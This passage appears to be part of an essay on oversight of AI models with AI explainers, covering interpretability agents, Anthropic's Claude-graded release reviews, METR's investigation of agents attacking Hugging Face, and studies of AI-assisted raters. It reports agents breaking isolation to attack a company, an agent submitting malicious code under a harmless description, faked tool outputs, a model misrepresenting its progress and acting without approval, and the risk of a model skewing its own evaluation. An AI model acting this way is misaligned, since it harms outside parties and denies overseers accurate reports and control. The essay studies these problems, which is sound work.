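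If Malfatti is right, the doctor could learn from an explainer whether or not it understands anything. The disagreement between Hills and Boyd also matters less here than it might seem, because Hills can accept that a report gives the doctor material from which she develops understanding. The doctor can easily work with the finding about short letters because she knows what letters are like and can see that patients will suffer if their family doctors write briefly. If the agent had instead reported that a particular attention head attends to the start of each letter, she could repeat the statement but not do much with it.

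The doctor could also learn from the agent's records by covering up the results, predicting what the model did with each letter and then checking her predictions. If she predicted well on letters she had not seen before, she would have the ability that Hills requires, even though a machine had set the exercises.

### Whether the agent has to be accountable

The doctor also has to rely on the agent having run its experiments properly. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) discusses a similar problem for scientists, who constantly depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Many philosophers think this is acceptable only because scientists can trust each other. Trust in this sense differs from reliance because someone I trust can betray me, which a rope I rely on cannot do. It is appropriate to trust only someone who can answer for what she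 does, and present AI systems cannot.

Scientists rely on instruments that they don't understand. Koskinen explains that they trust the people who designed them. But this trust requires someone to understand the instrument, and the computations in many AI systems are too fast and complex for any human to follow. She concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for such systems, so scientists rely on them blindly. Treating a scientist and her AI system as one extended agent would not help, since nobody could explain to colleagues how the AI part works.

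Koskinen gives the example of a printed patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but not if the mistake was less obvious. Koskinen does not object to using opaque systems to come up with hypotheses, as long as scientists justify the hypotheses in some other way.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks that Koskinen demands too much. He argues that people can take responsibility for a system without understanding everything that happens inside it, if they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents are responsible for what a three-year-old does, although they often do not know why he does it. Scientists do not fully understand their own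 minds either, but colleagues still trust them because methods such as replication and peer review catch many of their mistakes. Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would excuse the companies that build AI systems.

The comparison with parents is inconclusive. The law often makes parents pay for damage their children cause, but this liability does not always require understanding. Parents also know a lot about what three-year-olds are likely to do, and they take precautions such as putting scissors out of reach. This knowledge is close to what the tracing condition requires. It is less than Koskinen's full understanding, but more than knowing that the system usually works.

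*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann, 2025) offers another reply, using the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Ortmann argues that scientists do not need to trust that anyone understands the system. They need good evidence that it is reliable for their purpose, and they need to be able to trust the researchers who tested it. There are still people who can answer for the system, but they answer for how it was tested.

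This works well for AlphaFold2 because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction. It works less well for interpretability agents because researchers have not agreed on how to measure what a model is doing. The human explanations that Haklay and colleagues used as a standard turned out to be partly wrong.

Koskinen has since denied that developers can be responsible for how their opaque systems process information. In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters argues that some uncertainty about what led to a conclusion is inevitable, even when only humans are involved.

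### Who understands the explainer

The doctor uses an agent because she cannot understand the hospital's model on her own. But the agent also runs on a language model, which may be harder to understand than the hospital's. If someone must understand the agent before the doctor can rely on it, that person will probably need another explainer, which someone must also understand. Either this goes on forever or people eventually rely on a system that no one understands.

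The first steps of this regress already exist. InterpAgent uses language models to write hypotheses and to judge some of them. In the experiment by Haklay and colleagues, GPT-5 graded explanations that Claude had written, but both had probably learned about the same circuit during training, so GPT-5 was not an independent check. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a model may repeat the same error in every explanation it writes. If developers then use those explanations to improve the next explainer, the errors may become harder to find.

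The regress arises only if we must understand whatever we use to understand something else, which is not always the case. A student can learn anatomy from a teacher without knowing how the teacher's brain works. Likewise, the doctor may not have to understand the agent in the way the tracing condition requires her to understand the hospital's model. She does need good reason to think the agent's reports are right, and this reason cannot come only from another explainer with the same faults.

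A good record could justify a doctor's reliance on an AI agent's explanation, as Ortmann suggests, but the agent may have earned that record on questions that differ from the doctor's. Tools that were good at finding planted secrets did not help with ordinary mistakes, and an agent may do well on published circuits because its training data included them. Barez and colleagues recommend testing explainers on cases with known answers and giving estimated error rates with every finding. These rates would be of little use to the hospital unless the test cases resembled its own model and were not in the explainer's training data.

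Simpler tools would reduce how much people must take on trust. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes HARP, an agent that uses no specially trained explainers. Given an activation, HARP searches a database for texts that produced similar activations and guesses what the texts have in common. It then tests the guess with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that indicates whether a concept is present. HARP matched or beat sparse autoencoders and activation oracles on several tasks, including finding the concepts in an activation. An overseer could read the retrieved texts and judge whether they had anything in common. But a language model still decides what to look for and what the results mean, so this shortens the regress but doesn't end it.

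The hospital could also replace the target model with a simpler one. Peters points out that simple models, such as decision trees, often do as well as neural networks when the data are already organised into meaningful categories. A short set of rules based on symptoms, age and test results would need no explainer, because the doctor could read the rules. Referral letters are not organised like this, so the hospital would probably need a language model to extract the symptoms. This would still be an improvement, because the doctor could check the symptoms against the letter.

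If the hospital keeps its model, the doctor can test the agent's findings herself. Any programmer could rename the variables in the code that confused Gemma and see the mistake disappear. The agent suggested that the names were the cause, and nobody has to understand the agent to see that it was right. This is the use of opaque AI that Koskinen accepts. A finding about letter length is just as easy to check, and the result would come from the hospital's model, not from the agent.

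She could not do this for every explanation. Karvonen and colleagues produced thousands, at about $1 to $2 each, which is too many to check by hand. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, for example 5%. This would show roughly how often the agent is wrong, but any particular mistake would have a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The doctor should therefore also pick out the findings that matter most to patients and check those herself. She would still miss any fault that the agent had not investigated, unless she tried some unusual letters of her own.

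Her letters also could not test a report that the model suspects it is being tested. She would have to rely instead on the agent's record, which probably comes from tests with planted secrets, and success in those tests did not carry over to ordinary behaviour.

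## Anthropic's use of its own models to review a new model

A company that develops a model also has to decide whether to approve it, and it can examine the model much more closely than the doctor can. Anthropic has its models' training records, can change their activations and can run them as often as it likes. It still relies heavily on AI explainers, most of them other Claude models. It describes these reviews in system cards, the long reports it publishes when it releases a model.

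### What Claude models did in the review

Training produces far more text than Anthropic's staff could read. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of what the model wrote and did during training. It had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarise them and then rate each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. The review found invented stock prices, claims to have used tools that had failed, and claims that a programming task was finished when only some of the tests had passed. Anthropic saw no sign that the model was consistently pursuing unexpected goals. But Sonnet 4.5 rated the summaries rather than the transcripts, so its ratings could not reflect anything the summaries left out.

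Anthropic also runs an automated behavioural audit, which puts the model in situations that training and small trials might not produce. The auditor is another Claude model, a "helpful-only" version of Opus that lacks the usual training against harmful behaviour. It plays the user, invents tool outputs and can rewind a conversation to try something else. Researchers spent many days devising the several hundred scenarios it uses, and a separate classifier looks for needlessly unrealistic moves. The auditor conducted and scored about 2,400 investigations of each model. On the overall measure of misbehaviour, Opus 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.5, the best earlier model.

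Anthropic used other Claude models to grade Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 scored more than a hundred coding scenarios from 1 to 10 on qualities such as honesty and caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out possible faults in conversations that users had rated or flagged, and Opus 4.5 confirmed them. In these conversations, Opus 4.6 misrepresented its progress on tasks more often than Opus 4.5 did, but it did so less often in another test based on older conversations. Anthropic published both results and admitted that, for some kinds of fault, it had not checked the graders' judgement as fully as it would have liked.

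Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested the model itself, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the system that measures it. Anthropic thinks this risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, because the company's training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous goals of this kind and because it found no evidence of any. The second reason is circular if any of the search for evidence relied on software that the model had helped to repair. Anthropic also warns that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" as models improve and schedules stay tight.

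In a separate report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic defines sabotage to include a model's tampering with an organisation's decision-making as well as with its computers. Slanting the analysis of a test result during a release review would fit this definition.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), described most of the system card as "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". This fairly describes much of the scoring, but it leaves out the researchers who wrote the scenarios and the outside specialists who tried to get dangerous help from the model. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a LessWrong essay, makes the narrower complaint that Anthropic acknowledges this circularity without resolving it.

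Anthropic has kept using the audit, and when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it called the model its most aligned to date on this measure, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Comparisons like this are more trustworthy than single scores, because an auditor that is too lenient is probably too lenient with every model. But they can mislead if a newer model is better at recognising tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than Opus 4.5 that it might be in a test, though other analysis by Anthropic and outsiders suggested that it could often tell without mentioning it.

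In September 2026, Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", and Claude models made those ratings too. Researchers can at least compare such a rating with what they remember of their own projects, but no one can check a summary of a transcript from memory if no person has read the transcript.

### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

Outside investigators can depend on AI just as much. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents should have been working in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI into what the agents had done and why. Two of the three investigators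 came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research.

The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. These agents often managed teams of other agents, looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and they often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check this work by hand, but in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents.

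They give three reasons to be cautious about the results. The first is that the agents make ordinary errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for transcripts in which agents had faked the output of their own tools found 96, but it missed several others that the investigators knew about.

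The second is bias. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first account might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

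The third is deception. About 5% of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using a model to report on a group that included copies of it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have caught one.

Some of the investigators' checks used evidence from outside the agents' reports. They looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and the results indicated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Many transcripts were missing small parts, so the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity. OpenAI also gave them the exact times of 20 actions, which they used to test their method of estimating the times of the others. These checks suggest that the record was largely complete and in roughly the right order,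 but they can't confirm an analysis agent's account of what another agent was trying to do.

METR concludes that it understands this incident less confidently than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It also thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

### When explainer and target share an origin

GPT-5.6 Sol's charitable accounts are what one would expect if related models share habits of judgement, but they don't prove it. Language models may instead tend to adopt the viewpoint of any narrator. One way to find out would be to give the same transcripts to an unrelated model. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, asked whether METR could have used Claude or an openly available model instead.

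A numerical example shows the effect shared errors would have. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and an explainer misses one fault in ten and never raises a false alarm. It clears 820 models, of which 20 are faulty. A second explainer with the same error rate then examines those 820.

- If its mistakes have nothing to do with the first explainer's, it misses 2 of the 20 faults. About 0.25% of the models that both have cleared are faulty.
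- If it shares most of the first explainer's blind spots, it might miss 16 of the 20. About 2% of the models that both have cleared are faulty, compared with 2.4% after the first explainer alone.

An overseer would see two favourable reports in either case. In the second, the extra report has told her almost nothing.

An explainer that resembles the model it explains can do more damage than two explainers that resemble each other, because whatever caused the model's fault may also keep the explainer from detecting it. For example, the hospital's model might rank short letters low because it learned from its training data that doctors write briefly about minor complaints. An explainer trained on much the same data might have learned the same assumption. It would then not flag the ranking as odd, and might report that the model puts minor complaints last, which is the explanation the doctor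 hopes for.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong essay, applies the point to Anthropic. The evaluators of Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Its argument is a reason to give the evaluators' agreement less weight, though nobody has measured how much less for these reviews. It gives no reason to believe the opposite of what the evaluators reported.

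Using another company's model would only partly help. Claude and GPT-5 come from different companies, yet both had apparently memorised the same published circuit. Related models also differ, and Anthropic's auditor lacks some of the training its targets received, so it may not share every tendency that training produced.

Testing an auditor on models with known faults is better than guessing how independent it is. Anthropic reports that its audit system, with a human reviewer involved, identified models trained to sabotage the company. This is evidence that a Claude auditor can catch a dangerous model. But a fault planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that the auditor and the model it audits both picked up in training.

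The argument from shared origin also applies much less to criticism than to approval. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, and had a Claude model review one section. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review took 24 minutes and began by acknowledging that a Claude model was assessing claims about Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, then criticised it on three grounds:

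- One part was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published a more abstract account.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Its staff could check whether the mechanism had failed, so it did not matter who had raised the point. Readers, however, can only take the word "candid" on trust, and a model that shares Anthropic's assumptions might well find Anthropic's account candid.

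### More material than people can read

Shared errors would be a good reason to have people read the transcripts, but there is too much text. One person would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years, to read 300,000 training transcripts at five minutes each. METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, and one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about fifty hours of reading. The investigators write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

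People could instead read a random sample, which would reveal common faults but probably miss rare ones. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains something dangerous. Someone who reads 200 at random has about a 2% chance of seeing one. An AI that reads all 300,000 will encounter about thirty, and even if it misses half of them at random, it will almost certainly flag at least one. Overseers have good reason to want this help, which no human team can replace.

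The calculation changes if the AI reader's misses are not random. A reader that consistently fails to recognise the behaviour could miss all thirty examples, and giving it more transcripts would not help. So people should also read some transcripts that the AI marked harmless. They would probably not find the rarest dangers, but they could discover whole types of behaviour that the AI doesn't flag.

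The amount of material is also partly a matter of choice. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was releasing models only a month or two apart and giving outside testers just days. The investigators at OpenAI were first given two days, and OpenAI twice invited them back when the data proved incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can check it. A company can relieve such a bottleneck by having AI do more of the checking or by slowing down, but only slowing down gives people time to understand what they approve.

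Summaries can mislead even the people who read them. One commenter on METR's report imagined an employee who receives alerts about hundreds or thousands of agents and sees only summaries of summaries. If the summarising models are biased in the agents' favour, each layer makes the behaviour look a little more innocent, and the employee may never see a reason to open the original.

### Who understands the model at the decision

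For Opus 4.6, three internal teams tested the model's dangerous capabilities and summarised their findings in a report. A fourth, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised the report. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks. These two decided which safety standard the model required, and Anthropic released it under that standard. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results.

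The two deciders clearly meet part (b) of the tracing condition, since their role is to answer for the decision. It is harder to say whether they meet part (a). They received a report and a critique of it, and Claude had helped analyse some of the results behind both. But part (a) concerns what the system can do and what effects its use may have, so they could meet it without reading any transcripts themselves.

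One finding from the review is that when Opus 4.6 had to forward an email that was not in the user's inbox, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent that. When it had to label an issue in a software project that did not exist, it created the project and the issue. Someone who had read about both cases could predict roughly what the model would do with a missing invoice, and could run it to check. This counts as understanding, even though it began with a report. Human users also contributed to the discovery, since employees who tried the model had already noticed it taking actions that nobody had approved, and Anthropic developed new tests in response.

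The hardest judgement in the review also depended on people. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, which would have required stricter safeguards. The model's results had roughly reached the point where automated tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with existing or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. They were judging from experience, much as the doctor does when she tries her own letters. But 16 people is a small group, and they have an interest in the outcome because they work for the company that wants to release the model.

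Anthropic has since added more outside scrutiny. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has sections on how to choose external reviewers of its risk reports and what access to give them. METR had already reviewed part of the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic had shown the reviewers, including passages it had withheld from the public and an internal review of the report. Outside reviewers are less likely to share the company's assumptions, although they too may need AI to get through the evidence.

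The Next Web also reports that the decision to raise the risk level in August was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. People who can argue about a model usually understand something about it, and these senior people at least had not all accepted one explainer's verdict.

But being in a position to understand a model requires more than being able to ask about it. Suppose the Responsible Scaling Officer asks whether anything in the training transcripts suggested a hidden goal. The question passes through a team leader to a researcher, who knows what Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its summaries and how it rated the transcripts. If she has also read a good number of the transcripts, including some rated harmless, she can answer partly from her own knowledge and explain how far to trust the ratings. If she hasn't, she can only consult Claude again. The officer would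 then be responsible for relying on Claude, as the doctor is for relying on her explainer, but nobody in the chain would understand this part of the model.

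## Human raters who judge AI answers with an AI assistant

Anthropic's officers and the doctor all judge an AI system with help from AI. Single cases can't show whether the help improves their judgement, because nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Experiments can show this by giving some people an AI assistant and others none, then comparing both groups' answers with known correct answers. In these experiments, help from AI often makes people agree with the AI more, even when it is wrong, though some kinds of help avoid this, at least for a while.

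### The aim of amplified oversight

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, the model may learn to give answers that only look good. Amplified oversight, which many researchers call scalable oversight, is the plan to use AI to help people judge AI output that they could not judge well alone.

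*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, starts from an ideal in which people know everything that a system "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always endorse those outputs correctly. This would be enough to rule out misalignment. Amplified oversight applies the ideal to one output at a time, aiming for human feedback as good as if the person understood all the reasons behind the output and could reflect on her decision without limit. People would not normally understand the reasons of a system more capable than they are, so the plan is to have AI make those reasons understandable. For example, an AI could point to the flawed lines of a contract, and a person could then quickly judge whether they go against what she wanted from the contract.

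This standard applies to the feedback, and the tracing condition applies to the person who gives it. The reader of the contract meets both because she can see the flaw for herself once she knows where to look. If the AI had only told her to reject the contract and she had done so, her feedback would have been just as good, but she could not have explained it. So whether amplified oversight leaves anyone able to answer for a decision depends on the kind of help people get.

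### Checking facts with an assistant

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared nine versions of AI help for human raters. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and three trained fact-checkers voted on the correct verdict for each. A typical sentence might state that certain nutrients act as fertilisers for algae.

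The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence word for word, explained whether the evidence supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the assistant's confidence as the proportion of valid runs that gave this verdict.

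The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and had no special skill in checking facts. In the first round, 475 of them worked without help and were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of several raters was right for 80.6% of the sentences, and the assistant alone was right for 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest gave 89.3%, which was better than either alone, a result researchers call complementarity. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

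The second round tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 hard sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. The researchers divided the raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. Some saw only its search results, and some also saw the quotations it had selected. Others saw its reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence as well. One group read two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The researchers warned everyone who had help that the assistant could be wrong.

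Only the search results combined with the selected quotations made people significantly more accurate overall. The search results alone made almost no difference, and the debate group did slightly worse than people without help. We can see why by separating the sentences the assistant judged correctly from those it got wrong.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
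|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the fact that the assistant was right for 60.5% of these sentences. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the assistant was right, but much worse than people without help when it was wrong. The warnings did not prevent this over-reliance. In a further test, raters could double their pay by being right at least 80% of the time, and they still over-relied on the reasoning and verdicts. Automatic trust, which would make Otto's notebook part of his mind, led to errors here.

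People who saw only the evidence had to reach a verdict themselves. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. When they showed only the evidence to 264 people and took majority verdicts, accuracy on the hard sentences rose to 84.5%. Combining these verdicts with the assistant's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy for the whole set. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

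Raters without help improved with practice, from 75.1% accuracy on the whole set to 82.7% by the third round. By then, the quotations no longer made raters more accurate on the hard sentences, and the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than raters without help. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore hold back experienced people, and a hospital that tested its explainer on new staff would have to test it again a year later.

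The doctor's explainer could work the same way. It could show her twenty letters and where the model ranked each one, but withhold its own conclusion. If she noticed that the short letters were all near the bottom, she could tell the patient's family how she knew. She would still depend on the explainer's choice of letters, just as the raters depended on the assistant's choice of quotations. The assistant could not invent quotations, because they were word for word, but it could leave out an important one.

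### Fewer corrections of the AI's mistakes

The benefit has been harder to reproduce outside fact-checking, which is a narrow task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI on long texts, expert-level questions and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to confirm. The raters were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing could have added at most 8.9 percentage points.

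On the questions that GPT-5-mini was least sure about, Xu and colleagues also showed raters its two most likely answers with short explanations. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but by only 5.3 when it was wrong, and the smaller gain may have been chance. They tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

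In another version, the AI divided each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This helped with questions that divide naturally, but not with deception. When raters were judging whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the assistant might divide the conversation into questions about gardening advice and never ask about the AI's behaviour. An explainer that chooses the doctor's questions could cause the same problem. If it asked her only whether the model had recognised the symptoms in each letter, she could answer every question correctly and never think about length.

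Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger study on safety questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions and used the most common answer among three raters for each question. Without help, these groups were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Some raters saw Sonnet's three best answers, each with a reason, but their overall accuracy was about the same, at 61.7%.

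Overall accuracy was similar with and without Sonnet's suggestions, but raters did worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong. Of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Raters answered about 127 of these correctly without help, but only about 71 with Sonnet's suggestions. They gained almost as many correct answers on the questions Sonnet got right. A second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini divided up the questions, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but raters' accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters without help were right 89.7% of the time, while those with the two kinds of help were right 81.2% and 84.9% of the time.

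Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove the help caused these changes, since the groups may have differed in other ways. But Jain and colleagues found much the same pattern when they divided one pool of raters into groups, so differences in who took part probably don't explain it.

Offering raters three answers did not solve the problem. On a set of questions about lying models, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its three was right, raters who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11% of the time. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in them, so the raters could not have been following its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answer came with a more convincing reason. The doctor could have the same difficulty with an explainer that gives several possible reasons why a letter ranked low.

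The study also suggests that a second company's model is a less independent check than a person. On a scale where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones, Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while a human rater paired with a model scored 0.41. People who think for themselves can therefore catch errors that a second AI would share. In the study by Xu and colleagues, for example, people were good at spotting manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. People lose some of this advantage if help from an AI makes their mistakes resemble its own.

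### Rating an answer and understanding a model

Most of these raters had to decide whether an answer was right. Someone could become very good at this without knowing what kinds of mistakes the model tends to make. The doctor needs to know that, because she approves a model for letters that no one has written yet and so has to predict how it will handle them. Even in the tests of deception, raters judged a particular conversation rather than predicting what the model would do in others.

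The closest evidence on prediction comes from AI agents. Tools that read a model's activations did not make them better at predicting how a change would affect the model's behaviour. People might be different, because they know less about language models but may have a better sense of how a strange case differs from an ordinary one. It would be risky to infer from a rater's accuracy that she could predict the model's behaviour, and riskier to infer it from her confidence.

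AI help can make raters more confident without a matching gain in ability. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who worked through Gemini's smaller questions reported more confidence than raters without help. The researchers combined human and AI answers by taking whichever had the higher confidence, so they used the aided raters' answers more often. The combined result was no more accurate than with unaided raters, and may have been slightly less so. The aided raters were likely more confident in part because they had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work.

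People who read someone else's solution can easily feel that they could have produced it. The doctor might feel this about an explainer's report, particularly if she has corrected a few words in it. When the hospital tests her predictions on new letters, it could also ask her beforehand how many she expects to get right without the explainer. If she expects nine out of ten and gets five, she learns how much she overrated her understanding.

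### Measuring the human share of a decision

Even an overseer who understands a system may contribute little to the decisions she makes with it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to measure her contribution. They use entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. Write X for the person's decision and Y for the aid's recommendation. Her share of responsibility is then:

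share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about her decision for someone who hasn't seen the recommendation. It equals the sum of p log₂ p over all her possible decisions, with the sign reversed, where p is the probability of each decision. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. If she always follows the aid, no uncertainty remains and her share is 0. If her decisions are unrelated to the aid's recommendations, knowing the recommendation doesn't reduce the uncertainty and her share is 1.

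Suppose the doctor sorts letters into urgent and routine with an aid that calls half of them urgent, and she agrees with it equally often on both kinds. She then also calls half of them urgent, so H(X) is 1. If she agrees 95% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is:

H(X|Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

Her share is therefore about 0.29. If she agrees 70% of the time, her share is 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88. At 50%, it reaches 1, because the aid's recommendation then does not help predict what she will do.

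Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle, and the student had to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped, and for half of the students they overlapped so much that the items were hard to tell apart. A red or green light showed what an automatic system had concluded. Every student worked with two systems, one that judged 69% of items correctly and one that judged 87% correctly.

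The experiment compared three kinds of responsibility. Theoretical responsibility is the share a perfectly rational person would have if she knew how good she and the system were. Measured responsibility came from the students' decisions. Felt responsibility came from a 1-to-7 questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they had relied more on the system than on their own abilities.

| Student's task | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
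|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' shares largely matched the theory's predictions: they were lower when the system was more accurate and higher when the student was more accurate. The exception was students with the hard task and the accurate system, who should have left nearly everything to the system but whose share was almost four times the theoretical one. They would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability.

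These students relied too little on the AI, while the raters who saw reasoning and verdicts relied too much. One difference is that the light gave no reasons, and people may find it easier to overrule a light than an argument. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, yet they remained overconfident.

In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task. One of their two systems was tuned to avoid missing defects, so it caught 99.6% of them but also flagged 65% of good items. The students' measured share was 85% with this system, compared with 43% with the ordinary accurate one. A system that raises many false alarms leaves more for the human to decide, even if it is good at telling the items apart. The people who tune an explainer therefore influence how much of the decision is left to the doctor.

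The students' sense of responsibility followed their measured share quite closely, but it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. This could be a problem when a system's reputation is wrong. For example, a doctor who thinks a poor explainer is excellent may feel that little depends on her when a great deal does.

### What the share leaves out

The share measures how far a person's decisions can be predicted from the aid's recommendations, not her reasons for making them. Two doctors might both agree with the aid 95% of the time. The first reads every letter, agrees because the aid is usually right, and can explain each case in which she overrules it. The second approves recommendations without reading them and overrules one in twenty on a whim. Both have a share of 0.29, but only the first can answer the family's questions. A third doctor,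 who ignores the aid and tosses a coin, has a share of 1.

The measure can even give a low score to someone who never looks at the aid. Suppose half of the letters are urgent, a doctor working without the aid is right 97.5% of the time, and the aid is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes. They will agree on about 95% of letters because both are usually right, so her score is about 0.28. The aid would have reached nearly the same decisions without her, and in that sense she adds little. But she made every decision herself, and it would be odd to say she was not responsible for them.

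Douer and Meyer say that their measure is an average over many decisions and cannot determine who was responsible for one past event. The family is asking about a single letter. The measure also assumes that people behave consistently, but raters don't while they are learning. It measures causal responsibility, a person's contribution to the outcome, which Douer and Meyer distinguish from the duties that come with a role. A hospital can give a doctor the duty of approving a decision to which she contributes almost nothing, and they warn that this could expose her to unjustified blame.

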